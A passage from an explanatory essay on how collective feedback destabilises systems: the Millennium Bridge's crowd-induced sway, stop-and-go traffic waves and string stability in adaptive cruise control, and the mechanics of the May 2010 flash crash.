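| North | 81 m | 1.05 Hz |
| Centre | 144 m | 0.49 Hz |
| South | 108 m | 0.77 Hz |

Only the north span's lowest frequency is close to an ordinary walking rhythm, yet the north span swayed less often than the other two.

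### What the crowd tests measured

Arup found a few earlier descriptions of crowds making bridges sway, but none gave the force involved. So the firm had people walk on moving surfaces in laboratories at Imperial College and Southampton University. It also ran crowd tests on the bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000.

In most of the crowd tests, a known number of people walked across one span and back while instruments recorded the deck's acceleration. If the crowd stays the same size and the sway is steady, the energy people put in during each cycle must equal the energy lost to damping. The engineers had already measured the damping by shaking the empty bridge with a machine, so they could calculate how hard each person was pushing on average.

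The result was a simple proportion:

F = k × V,

where F is the average sideways push from one walker and V is the sideways velocity of the deck. (Ingenia writes the constant as K, which here already stands for stiffness.) Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, a paper by two Arup engineers, propose a value for k of 300 newtons for each metre per second. When the deck is moving at 10 centimetres a second, each walker therefore pushes it with about 30 newtons, the weight of 3 kilograms, in the direction it is already going.

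Newland, the independent technical adviser to the trust that funded the bridge, describes a typical test on the north span in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. The engineers told people to walk at the pace that matched the span's natural frequency and gradually increased their number. The deck's acceleration rose only slightly until 166 people were walking on the span, which can hold perhaps 700. The acceleration then increased so violently that the engineers stopped the test.

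### From a push to a critical number

The critical number of walkers depends on how these pushes add up. If all N walkers were in the middle of the span, where the deck moves most, their total force would be kN times the deck's velocity. But people near the ends feel less movement and so push less, and their pushes also do less to swing the span. For a crowd spread evenly along a span that sways in a simple arc, these two effects together halve the total force to ½kN times the velocity, which lowers the total damping from c₀ to c₀ − ½kN. Each walker therefore changes the damping by σ = −½k. If k is 300, this is −150 newtons per metre per second, and the total damping reaches zero at N = c₀/150.

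The natural damping c₀ can be calculated from values that Strogatz and colleagues give for the north span. The moving mass is 113,000 kg, the frequency is 1.03 Hz, and the damping ratio is 0.0075, meaning that the span has 0.75 per cent of the damping that would stop it oscillating altogether. Then

c₀ = 2 × 0.0075 × 113,000 × (2π × 1.03) ≈ 11,000,

and the critical number is 11,000/150, or about 73 people.

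In the test, the sway began to grow violently at 166 walkers, more than twice the calculated limit. Part of the gap may come from how people respond to very small movements. Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed that limit. People seemed to keep walking at random until something, possibly the wind, set the deck moving. If so, a value of k measured on a moving deck would overstate how strongly people respond to one that is almost still.

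The damping figure, c₀, is also uncertain. Belykh and colleagues use 29,251 in their simulations for a span of the same mass, which would raise the critical number to 195 with σ at −150. But that value implies a damping ratio of about 2 per cent, and Newland puts the bridge's original ratios at typically 1 per cent or less, so the lower figure for c₀ is probably more accurate.

If c₀ is 11,000 and the critical number was 166, each walker changed the damping by about −66, not −150. The formula explains why there is a threshold and how damping, mass and frequency affect it, but with the published values it underestimates the north span's threshold by a factor of about two, which is an error on the safe side.

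The formula also helps explain why the north span swayed least often. For a given mass and damping ratio, c₀ is proportional to frequency, so walkers have less damping to overcome on a span that sways slowly. The bridge weighs about 2 tonnes per metre, and if its spans have similar damping ratios, the centre span should start to sway at about half the crowd density that the north span would.

### How much damping one walker removes

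If the critical number is 160, close to the number in the test, each walker removes 1/160 of the bridge's natural damping, or about 0.6 per cent. The table shows how this affects a small sway on the north span, calculated from the same mass and natural damping as before.

| People walking | Natural damping left | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Halves in 14 seconds |
| 80 | 50% | Halves in 28 seconds |
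| 150 | 6% | Halves in about 4 minutes |
| 159 | 0.6% | Halves in 38 minutes |
| 161 | −0.6% | Doubles in 38 minutes |
| 200 | −25% | Doubles in 57 seconds |

The change from 159 to 161 people would be hard to notice at the time, because the sway grows slowly just above the threshold. A crowd only slightly too large might leave before anyone feels the sway.

Strogatz and colleagues point out that because the sway grows slowly, if engineers add walkers too quickly during a test, the crowd will be well past the critical number by the time the deck visibly responds. After allowing for this delay, the researchers estimate the north span's critical number at about 148.

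The true threshold may have been lower than 160 people. In the test, the sway took about 60 seconds to reach 20 millimetres once it started to grow. With a threshold of 160, a sway under 166 people would take more than six minutes to double. Either the crowd was far above the threshold, or people pushed harder as the deck moved more. Both are plausible. People widen their stance on a swaying deck, which increases their sideways push.

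Whether a sway grows or dies away depends on how many people are walking, so engineers can't define the danger point as a certain size of sway. Low and Burnton explain that doubling the sway makes the damping remove four times as much energy, but people also put in four times as much because they push in proportion to the deck's velocity. If the crowd is too large, even a barely noticeable sway can keep growing, though a much bigger one will die away when few enough people are walking.

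### Why steps that are out of time don't cancel

Walkers' reactions to a moving deck add up even when their steps are uncoordinated, because everyone reacts to the same motion. Belykh and colleagues explain the physical mechanism using two walkers who are mirror images of each other.

Suppose one walker has just put down her left foot, 47 millimetres to the left of her centre of mass, and another has put down his right foot, 47 millimetres to the right of his. Each leg acts like a stiff, slightly tilted strut, so it pushes the deck outwards as well as down. With the average body mass and leg length used in the simulations, each sideways push is about 30 newtons. One push is to the left and the other is to the right, so they cancel.

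Now the deck slides 10 millimetres to the left. The feet move with it, but the bodies lag behind because of their inertia. The woman's left foot is now 57 millimetres out from her centre of mass, so her leg tilts more and her push to the left rises to about 37 newtons. The man's right foot is only 37 millimetres out, and his push to the right falls to about 24 newtons. The net push on the deck is 13 newtons to the left, the direction it has just moved. If the deck had moved right, the net push would have been to the right. Neither walker has changed pace or noticed the other.

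This effect can add energy to the sway because each step puts a foot down in a new position. The extra push depends on how far and in which direction the deck has moved since that foot landed, and during a short step the deck is usually still moving that way. If people never lifted their feet, the push would oppose the deck on its way back as much as it had helped on the way out, so it would add no energy over a full cycle. The effect can reverse if the deck changes direction at the wrong point in the step, which is one reason walkers make a bridge steadier at some combinations of walking rate and bridge frequency.

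People also keep their balance by choosing where to put the next foot. *Pedestrian lateral foot placement and lateral dynamic instability of bridges* (Bocian, 2020) presents this as the main source of the destabilising force. In one simulation by Belykh and colleagues, foot placement took energy out of the sway when walkers judged their own sideways motion relative to the deck, and added energy when they judged it relative to the still surroundings. Treadmill experiments with virtual reality give some support to the second behaviour, but there is little evidence so far, and a real crowd may contain both kinds of walker.

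### Did the walkers fall into step?

Arup's engineers originally gave a different explanation. In Ingenia, they write that people's steps first happen to coincide, which moves the deck slightly. People then find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their pushes line up and the sway grows. The engineers called this "synchronous lateral excitation".

Strogatz and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model of the kind described earlier, in which a swaying deck shifts the timing of people's steps. The crowd starts to synchronise at

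N = 4ζK / (πGCP),

where ζ is the damping ratio, K is the stiffness, G is a walker's maximum sideways push, C is how sensitive a walker's timing is to the sway, and P measures how many people naturally walk at close to the bridge's frequency. Greater damping raises the critical number. More sensitive walkers lower it, as does a crowd whose members all walk at close to the bridge's own rate. Above this number, the sway and the synchronisation begin together and strengthen each other.

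The model gives a realistic size for the sway and reproduces Arup's finding that the average push grows in proportion to the deck's velocity. But Strogatz and colleagues call their equation for the walkers "hypothetical but testable". They also chose C to fit the north-span test, so the model's agreement with the number of people in that test is not independent evidence that the walkers synchronised.

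The crowd tests can't easily settle the question, because synchronised and uncoordinated walkers can both produce a push proportional to velocity. On the north span, the engineers had also told people to walk at the bridge's own frequency. When people walk at that frequency, synchronisation is especially likely, and the method that Belykh and colleagues use to calculate an average σ breaks down.

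Evidence from other frequencies suggests that a crowd can make a bridge sway without walking in step with it. At Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge, instruments recorded a crowd exciting two sideways motions at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz. Neither matched the average walking rate, and the crowd couldn't have been in step with both. In London, Low and Burnton observed that people on a deck swaying at 0.48 Hz could walk at a normal pace along a snaking path, much as people do on a ship. Matching their steps to that sway would have meant walking at about half their usual rate.

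Belykh and colleagues reviewed reports from almost 30 bridges and found little direct evidence of synchronised footsteps. In what they consider the most definitive study, only about 20 per cent of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. A well-known video of the Millennium Bridge shows people's heads and upper bodies rocking from side to side together, but these would move with the deck even if their feet were landing at different times. The walkers are also moving forward at very different speeds.

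They then simulated three models of walkers. In the first, people could not change the timing of their steps, and the bridge still became unstable. In the other two, people could synchronise, but the sway began to grow before they did. Synchronisation was thus a result of the sway, although it could sometimes make the sway worse. The simulations show that a crowd can destabilise a bridge without synchronising, but not that this happened in London. Together with the field measurements, however, they make negative damping the better explanation.

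Belykh and colleagues (2021) call the textbook synchronisation story "wildly inaccurate". Allan McRobie, a Cambridge engineer, co-wrote both that paper and the 2005 one by Strogatz and colleagues. In *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, Czaplewski and Bocian (2025) state that synchronisation is neither the main cause of the sideways instability pedestrians produce nor necessary for it. Bocian also worked on the 2021 paper, so this is not an independent verdict, but the 2025 paper cites treadmill experiments as well as measurements on bridges.

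The disagreement matters for bridge design. If synchronisation were the cause, keeping people out of step would remove the danger, as it does for a marching column. If the cause is negative damping, 200 people walking completely out of step are still too many for a bridge with a critical number of 160. The remedy is then fewer walkers or more damping, and Arup chose to add dampers. A designer relying on the synchronisation theory could also conclude that a bridge with a natural frequency of 0.4 Hz is safe because nobody walks that slowly. Belykh and colleagues warn that this conclusion would be dangerous. According to Czaplewski and Bocian, the next European design codes still seem likely to include guidance based on synchronisation.

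### A second bridge, and Arup's warning

The Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, which is 275 metres long and sways at 0.91 Hz, shows a similar jump. In figures collected by Belykh and colleagues, the deck's peak sideways acceleration rose from 0.2 metres per second squared with 73 people on it to 1.2 with 145, equivalent to a sway of about 4 centimetres either side of centre.

The crowd had doubled, but the acceleration was six times as large. If everyone's pushes had simply added up in step, it would have doubled to about 0.4. If their steps had been random and the damping had stayed the same, it would have risen only to about 0.28. The two figures don't show exactly where the critical number lies, and a bridge with very little damping left would also respond strongly to random steps. But the original report describes an abrupt increase once the crowd reached a critical number, as the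 damping formula predicts. (The 73 people here have no connection with the 73 calculated for London.)

Arup's engineers warn in Ingenia that a bridge's good behaviour with fewer people than its critical number is no guide to how it will behave once that number is reached. The test with 73 people was therefore no basis for assuming that 145 would cause at most about twice as much movement. The engineers wanted a check for this kind of sway to become a standard part of bridge design.

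Ordinary bridges are at risk too. In *The London Millennium Footbridge*, Arup's main paper on the problem, Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) conclude that the sway had nothing to do with the bridge's unusual design, and they expect that it could happen on any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 Hz if enough people walked on it. The Auckland Harbour Bridge in New Zealand, a large road bridge with a conventional structure, swayed sideways at about 0.7 Hz when a crowd of demonstrators crossed it in 1975. According to Czaplewski and Bocian, it did so again during marches in 2004 and 2022. On most days it carries only vehicles, so even decades of normal traffic don't show how it will respond to a crowd on foot.

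## How do traffic jams form without an accident or a bad driver?

A disturbance in a lane of traffic can grow as it passes from each car to the one behind until traffic stops, even when all the drivers are competent.

### The ring experiment

Yuki Sugiyama, a physicist at Nagoya University, and his colleagues demonstrated this on a track with nothing on it to cause a jam. They put 22 cars on a flat circular circuit 230 metres round, with about 10.5 metres of road per car, including the car's own length. According to *An accident?* (2008), an Institute of Physics press release, they asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*, the experimenters' own account by Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, describes the instruction as following the car ahead at a suitable speed and distance.

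At first the traffic flowed freely, with all the cars moving at nearly the same, fairly high speed. Dense patches appeared and dissolved. Then a cluster of slow cars formed and persisted. *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, in the online mathematics magazine Plus, reports that some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

The cluster travelled backwards round the ring at about 20 km/h, as jams do on real motorways. Cars pulled away from the front while others arrived at the back, so the slow stretch kept shifting towards the cars approaching from behind.

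Whether a jam formed depended on the number of cars. Nakayama and colleagues report that no jam formed with 20 cars, but jams formed with 22 and with 23 within about ten minutes of the start. Their mathematical model predicted a threshold of about 20 cars. In the run with 23 cars, one slow car happened to dissolve the jam, but another jam soon formed.

Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 314-metre circular track inside a baseball stadium (*Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, 2013). Fifty-two students took turns driving, in sessions with 10 to 40 cars of the same model. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with 25 cars and jammed in the sessions with 28 to 34. With 28 or 30 cars, the researchers measured both free and jammed flow.

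Jams began at similar spacings on the two rings, somewhere between 11.5 and 10.5 metres of road per car on the first and between 12.6 and 11.2 on the second. Tadaki and colleagues compared their result with a Japanese expressway, where jams begin at about 25 cars per kilometre, or 40 metres per car. Free-flowing traffic there moves at 120 km/h, three times as fast as on the ring, and needs roughly three times the space.

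On the first day in the stadium, however, adding cars did not make their speeds vary more, even with 40 cars and less than 8 metres of road for each. Tadaki and colleagues thought the drivers had been extremely cautious, and they left that day's main sessions out of the rest of their analysis. That is fair in a study of ordinary driving, but the first day's result means that the critical number of cars depends on how people drive as well as on the length of the road.

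Some engineers doubt that jams on real roads start without a bottleneck. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) describes their view that every jam has one behind it, such as a merge or a hill, and that a jam seems to come from nowhere only because nobody has looked far enough for the cause. *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems*, a review, cites aerial photographs in which a jam appears on a busy highway, moves backwards and dissolves for no obvious reason, though the camera could have missed a small trigger. The ring experiments show that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but not how many everyday jams do. Nakayama and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck's role is to pack cars closely enough for the flow to become unstable, which would make both sides partly right.

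### A model with identical drivers

The model that Sugiyama's team used contains no bad drivers, because every driver in it follows the same rule. Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, write the rule as

dv/dt = a[V(h) − v].

Here v is the car's speed and h is its spacing, the distance from a point on the car to the same point on the car ahead. V(h) is the speed the driver wants at that spacing, called the *optimal velocity*. The sensitivity a sets how quickly she corrects her speed. If a is 2 per second and she is driving 1 metre per second below V(h), she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared.

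Steady traffic, with every car at the same spacing and speed, satisfies the rule, but it may not stay steady after a small disturbance. *A statistical mechanics approach to macroscopic limits of car-following traffic dynamics* (2021) gives the condition for stability as V′(h) < a/2, where V′(h) is how much the speed a driver wants rises for each extra metre of spacing. If V′(h) is greater than a/2, drivers adjust too slowly for how strongly spacing changes the speed they want, and the disturbance grows.

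Suppose a car slows briefly. The driver behind takes time to match its speed, so the gap between them shrinks. To restore the gap, she has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while. If she slows a lot for each metre lost, her speed can drop further than that car's did, and the driver behind her then has to respond to a larger drop.

Bando and colleagues fitted the model to Japanese motorways, with a = 2.0 per second and

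V(h) = 16.8[tanh(0.086(h − 25)) + 0.913]

in metres and seconds. Since a/2 is 1, traffic is unstable wherever an extra metre raises the wanted speed by more than 1 metre per second. The table follows from these values.

| Spacing | Wanted speed | Rise in wanted speed per extra metre | Steady flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 13 km/h | 0.74 m/s | Stable |
| 20 m | 31 km/h | 1.21 m/s | Unstable |
| 25 m | 55 km/h | 1.44 m/s | Unstable |
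| 30 m | 80 km/h | 1.21 m/s | Unstable |
| 35 m | 97 km/h | 0.74 m/s | Stable |

Traffic is unstable when the spacing between cars is about 18 to 32 metres, or 31 to 56 cars per kilometre. This instability occurs only at middling densities, whereas a bridge becomes less stable with every walker who adds to the sway. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) explains that speed hardly changes with spacing when traffic is very light or very dense. People drive at the speed they like on a nearly empty road, and everyone is slow anyway in very dense traffic.

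Most of the lag in this model comes from the time a car takes to reach its new speed, not from inattention. Bando and colleagues note that a following car typically copies its leader's movements about a second late, while the physical response of driver and machine takes only about a tenth of a second. When they added a separate reaction delay of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, the jams looked much the same. With the motorway values, traffic would be stable at every spacing only if drivers corrected their speed in less than about a third of a second (a above 2.9 per second) instead of half a second.

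### The gain from one car to the next

If the leader's speed rises and falls by 1 km/h and the follower's by 1.05 km/h, the *gain* is 1.05. A line of cars is *string stable* if the gain is at most 1 however quickly or slowly the leader's speed rises and falls.

The gain also shows where the a/2 in the stability condition comes from. Write f for V′(h), and let the leader's speed rise and fall smoothly at a rate ω, which is 2π divided by the time one cycle takes. With no separate reaction delay, the formula derived by Bando and colleagues becomes

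gain = 1 / √(1 + ω²(1/f² − 2/(af)) + ω⁴/(af)²).

For slow disturbances, ω is small, so the last term hardly matters. The gain is then above 1 whenever 1/f² < 2/(af), that is, when f > a/2.

At a spacing of 25 metres, the motorway values give a maximum gain of 1.05, which occurs when a car's speed rises and falls every 6.7 seconds. Growth of 5 per cent per car turns a dip of 1 km/h into one of about 11 km/h fifty cars back. The formula holds only for small disturbances, but if the dip kept growing at that rate, it would reach 55 km/h after about 82 cars, enough to stop traffic that had been moving at that speed.

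A follower behind a leader at constant speed always settles to that speed, for any positive values of a and f. Each driver in the model is therefore harmless individually, even in a line that amplifies disturbances. At this spacing, speed changes that repeat less often than about every 4.7 seconds grow as they pass back along the line, while more frequent ones shrink.

On the ring, a disturbance that has passed through all 22 cars returns to the car that started it and goes round again, so a short line of cars can behave like an endless one.

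### Tests of commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to keep a car at a chosen distance from the one ahead. It replaces the driver's habits with a rule, and engineers could in principle choose one that makes disturbances shrink. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested whether cars on sale in the United States did this. They drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a lead car that changed speed on a set schedule, and recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. They then fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and calculated that all seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances, meaning that a line of such cars would amplify disturbances.

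The researchers checked the calculation with a real line of seven identical cars, all set to follow as closely as the system allowed. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the last fell below 25 miles per hour. The drop in speed had grown from 6 miles per hour to more than 25, or by about 23 per cent per car. At that speed the system switched itself off, so the last driver had to take over just after the hardest braking in the line.

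The model fitted to pairs of cars correctly predicted the instability but underestimated its size. In its prediction, the last car slowed only to about 33 miles per hour.

The fitted model adds one response to the optimal velocity model, because the car also corrects for any difference between its speed and the speed of the car ahead. If sensor delay is ignored, a line of such cars is string stable when

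k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2,

where T is the time gap to the car in front, k₁ is how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ is how strongly it corrects a difference in speed. For the cars in the real line, the fitted values give only 0.59 at the shortest setting. The longest setting has a gap two and a half times as long, but the total rises only to 0.74, because the fitted responses are much weaker there.

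With the stronger responses, the time gap would have to be about 2.5 seconds for stability. At 50 miles per hour, that is about 64 metres instead of 26. Such a gap would take up a lot of road and tempt other drivers to cut in, so manufacturers have some reason to prefer a shorter one.

The instability varied between car models. In simulations at the shortest following setting, one mid-size SUV's system switched off in lines of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback's kept working in lines of up to 15. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, but that moderately long lines of them would still reduce some disturbances. This makes sense if the system amplifies speed changes at some frequencies and dampens them at others.

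Later tests support this. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which two cruise-controlled cars following a human driver were string unstable, with oscillations that grew quickly in longer lines. It also describes seven cars that travelled together for almost 500 km on public roads but had trouble staying in line because other drivers kept cutting in. Ordinary traffic may therefore break up long chains of identical cars before a disturbance grows very large, though each cut-in also forces someone to brake. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting how lines of vehicles move, still warns that commercial systems are not necessarily string stable.

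This doesn't prove that cruise control makes traffic worse, because Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers in the same way. They caution that the commercial systems might amplify disturbances less than people do.

### One car that calms the others

A single car can stop the wave on a ring by holding a nearly steady speed. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring and controlled the speed of one. After a wave formed, they kept that car close to the average speed of the traffic, slowing it further only when safety required it. When the car ahead sped up, the controlled car let a gap open. When the car ahead slowed again, the controlled car closed the gap instead of braking hard, so the drivers behind it met a much weaker wave.

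In the first run, a computer held the car at a speed the researchers chose. In the second, a trained human driver followed instructions to do the same. In the third, a computer calculated the average speed itself. The table compares the best period of control in each run with the period after the wave appeared.

| Who controlled the car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
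| Computer, given a speed | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| Trained driver | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| Computer, finding the speed itself | −55% | −28% | −2.5% |

The first run also showed that the controlled car's target speed matters. The car damped the wave best at 7.5 metres per second, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. When the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and having to slow down, and a wave came back. Returning to 7.5 damped it again, and the wave reappeared after they switched the controller off. Because the traffic changed each time the setting did, the controlled car was very probably the cause.

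These gains were measured, but under conditions that favoured them. The researchers told the other drivers to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody else would smooth the traffic by accident. Without that instruction, drivers might make weaker waves, leaving the controlled car less to improve. Nobody could overtake either, whereas on a motorway another driver can move into the gap the controlled car leaves.

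A 2022 trial on Interstate 24 near Nashville tested the idea on an open road with 100 controlled vehicles. It was part of the CIRCLES research project, and *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes it as the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway at the time. Fortune (2022) reported that the team hoped to show that controlling fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles would cut the traffic's energy use by 10 per cent, a figure that was a forecast rather than a measured result. Bayen, a researcher quoted in the article, expected the same average speed with less stopping and starting.

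*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the trial, a single vehicle driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. A roadside system that tracked all the traffic recorded these changes. This is good evidence that the effect can occur outside a ring, but it can't confirm the energy forecast, which concerns the whole flow of traffic. The cause is also less certain than on the ring, because waves on a highway sometimes disappear by themselves.

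### Tuning and numbers

Automated cars can worsen traffic or calm it, depending on how engineers tune them and how many are on the road. The table gives a rough calculation of both effects. It assumes that each human driver enlarges a dip in speed by 5 per cent and that each car's gain is the same for every rhythm. The dip at the back of a line is then the dip at the front multiplied by the gain of every car in the line. The 23 per cent figure comes from the cruise-control test, and the other gains for automated cars are invented.

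| A line of 50 cars | A 1 km/h dip becomes |
|---|---|
| 50 human drivers | 11 km/h |
| 40 human drivers and 10 automated cars that each add 23% | 56 km/h |
| 25 human drivers and 25 automated cars that each add 2% | 5.6 km/h |
| 48 human drivers and 2 automated cars that each pass on a quarter | 0.7 km/h |

The automated cars that add 2 per cent are still string unstable, but they halve the dip because they replace drivers who add more. The two calming cars reduce it far more, but their positions matter. If they are the 25th and 50th cars, the dip still grows to about 3 km/h before it reaches the first one. With fewer calming cars, it would have longer to grow between them.

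Engineers sometimes deliberately accept a gain above 1. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) presents a system that prioritizes small gaps between vehicles over strict string stability, so swings in speed are expected to grow along the line. The researchers simulate 30 identical vehicles and measure how quickly the demands on the brakes and accelerator increase from one vehicle to the next, so they can limit how many vehicles travel together.

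## How can trading programs that work as designed crash a market?

Traders in a market all react to the same price, and they move it whenever they buy or sell. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4 per cent from the previous day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. According to the official account of this "flash crash", the main trading programs did what their owners had set them to do.

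### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

That account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its summary.

The crash began in the E-mini, a contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Traders post offers to buy or sell E-minis at stated prices, and a computer at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) matches them. A large sale barely moves the price when many offers to buy are waiting, but when there are few, even a modest sale uses up the best offers and the seller has to accept a lower price for the rest.

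News about Europe's debt crisis had unsettled the markets all day, and the cushion had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm. Two minutes later a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

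The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. Its staff had entered some of those orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

Many of the first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms that use computers to trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these while the fund company's program was still selling, and the price fell about 3 per cent.

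With few other buyers left, the fast traders increasingly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer automatically stopped trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

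### How volume sped up the selling

The 9 per cent rule is based on the usually reasonable assumption that heavy trading means many people are willing to buy. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and at that rate it would need about 83 minutes to sell 75,000. But if fast traders start passing contracts back and forth and volume rises to 100,000 a minute, the program sells 9,000 a minute and would finish in just over eight minutes, although no new buyer has arrived.

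Albert Kyle, an economist who studied the crash, describes this loop in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He says the hot-potato trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

A simple model shows when such a loop would run out of control. Let V be the number of contracts that would change hands each minute without the program. Let m be the total trading that results from each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself and every time someone passes that contract on within the minute. If the program sold S contracts in the last minute, the volume was V + mS, so it now sells 0.09(V + mS). Its sales settle at

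S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m)

provided that m is below 1/0.09, or about 11. Above that value, each minute's sales generate enough volume to make the next minute's sales larger still. The table assumes that V is 10,000.

| Trades resulting from each contract sold (m) | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | Settles at 989 |
| 5 | Settles at 1,636 |
| 10 | Settles at 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows by more than 8% every minute |

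In the worst 14 seconds, the fast traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so m above 11 is at least plausible for short periods. But the real m must have changed from second to second, and the program didn't speed up without limit. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, an average of about 2,700 a minute.

A firm would be unlikely to discover this loop by testing its program on records of past trading, because the recorded prices and volumes don't change in response to the program's trades.

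### How much of the blame belongs to the sell program

Mother Jones (2010) reported that regulators had confirmed that a large sell order caused the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the regulators' report differently. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) wrote, "There was no one culprit", and pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers that afternoon.

The figures from the CFTC and SEC staff support both views. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions for the longer term sold about 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. That left 30,000 contracts without a lasting buyer. The program sold 35,000 of the 80,000, so without it there would have been no shortage of buyers if everyone else had behaved the same way. Yet the other sellers sold about 45,000 contracts, more than eight times the usual net selling for that time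 of day.

After the halt, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, yet the price rose rapidly throughout. Selling at that pace didn't cause a crash when there were enough buyers. Most likely, the program set off the crash in a market already short of buyers and would have done much less harm on an ordinary day.

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, a trade-press report published during the investigation, adds that about 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 pm and that the regulators were satisfied the seller was only hedging.

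The fast traders are the other main suspects. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade during market hours on 6 May and the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out the 16 most active that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. The combined holdings of these 16 accounts never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

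The researchers also measured, second by second, how the fast traders' holdings changed as the price moved. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. An inspector who had examined any of these accounts earlier in the week would therefore have seen the behaviour that later contributed to the crash, and it would have looked normal. Slower traders who also bought and sold all day for a living did change their pattern when prices collapsed.

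In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading immediately, ahead of everyone else. The traders slowed the fall when they bought the first contracts and made it worse when they sold them.

Researchers have also disagreed about how aggressively the program sold. A seller can post an offer and wait for a buyer, or accept the best bid at once, which pushes the price down more directly. As Kirilenko and colleagues recount, the market data company Nanex argued that the fund company never accepted bids at once. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do.

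Another dispute concerns *spoofing*, which means posting orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see more selling than there really is. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, pleaded guilty in a US court to spoofing, and US authorities have argued that his orders contributed to the crash. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used can't settle this, because they include only completed trades and a successful spoofer's orders are never completed. False orders could have frightened off buyers when buy orders were already scarce. But investors also made real sales of 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, so spoofing is more plausible as one of several causes than as the whole explanation.

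### What a five-second halt can do

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically stops trading after a large or sudden price change. The one that stopped the E-mini guards against chains of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's system calculates that such a chain would move the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 per cent, it halts trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody can buy or sell. The exchange then restarts the market with an auction, as it does each morning.

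The halt interrupts the loop because the price stops falling, so programs have no new fall to react to and buyers have time to post offers to buy. It probably did little to slow the 9 per cent program directly, since five seconds without trading removes only a small part of a one-minute count, and the program sold faster afterwards. The fall seems to have ended because buyers returned.

The E-mini halt did not protect the market for individual shares. Traders who bought cheap E-minis had been selling shares at the same time to profit from the difference in price, which spread the fall to the share market. At about 2:45, many firms' systems detected the sudden drop and automatically paused trading. Each pause was prudent, because the prices might have been errors, or some disaster might have happened that the firm hadn't heard about yet. But these firms normally supplied many of the offers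 to buy, so when many of them paused together, some shares had almost no buyers left.

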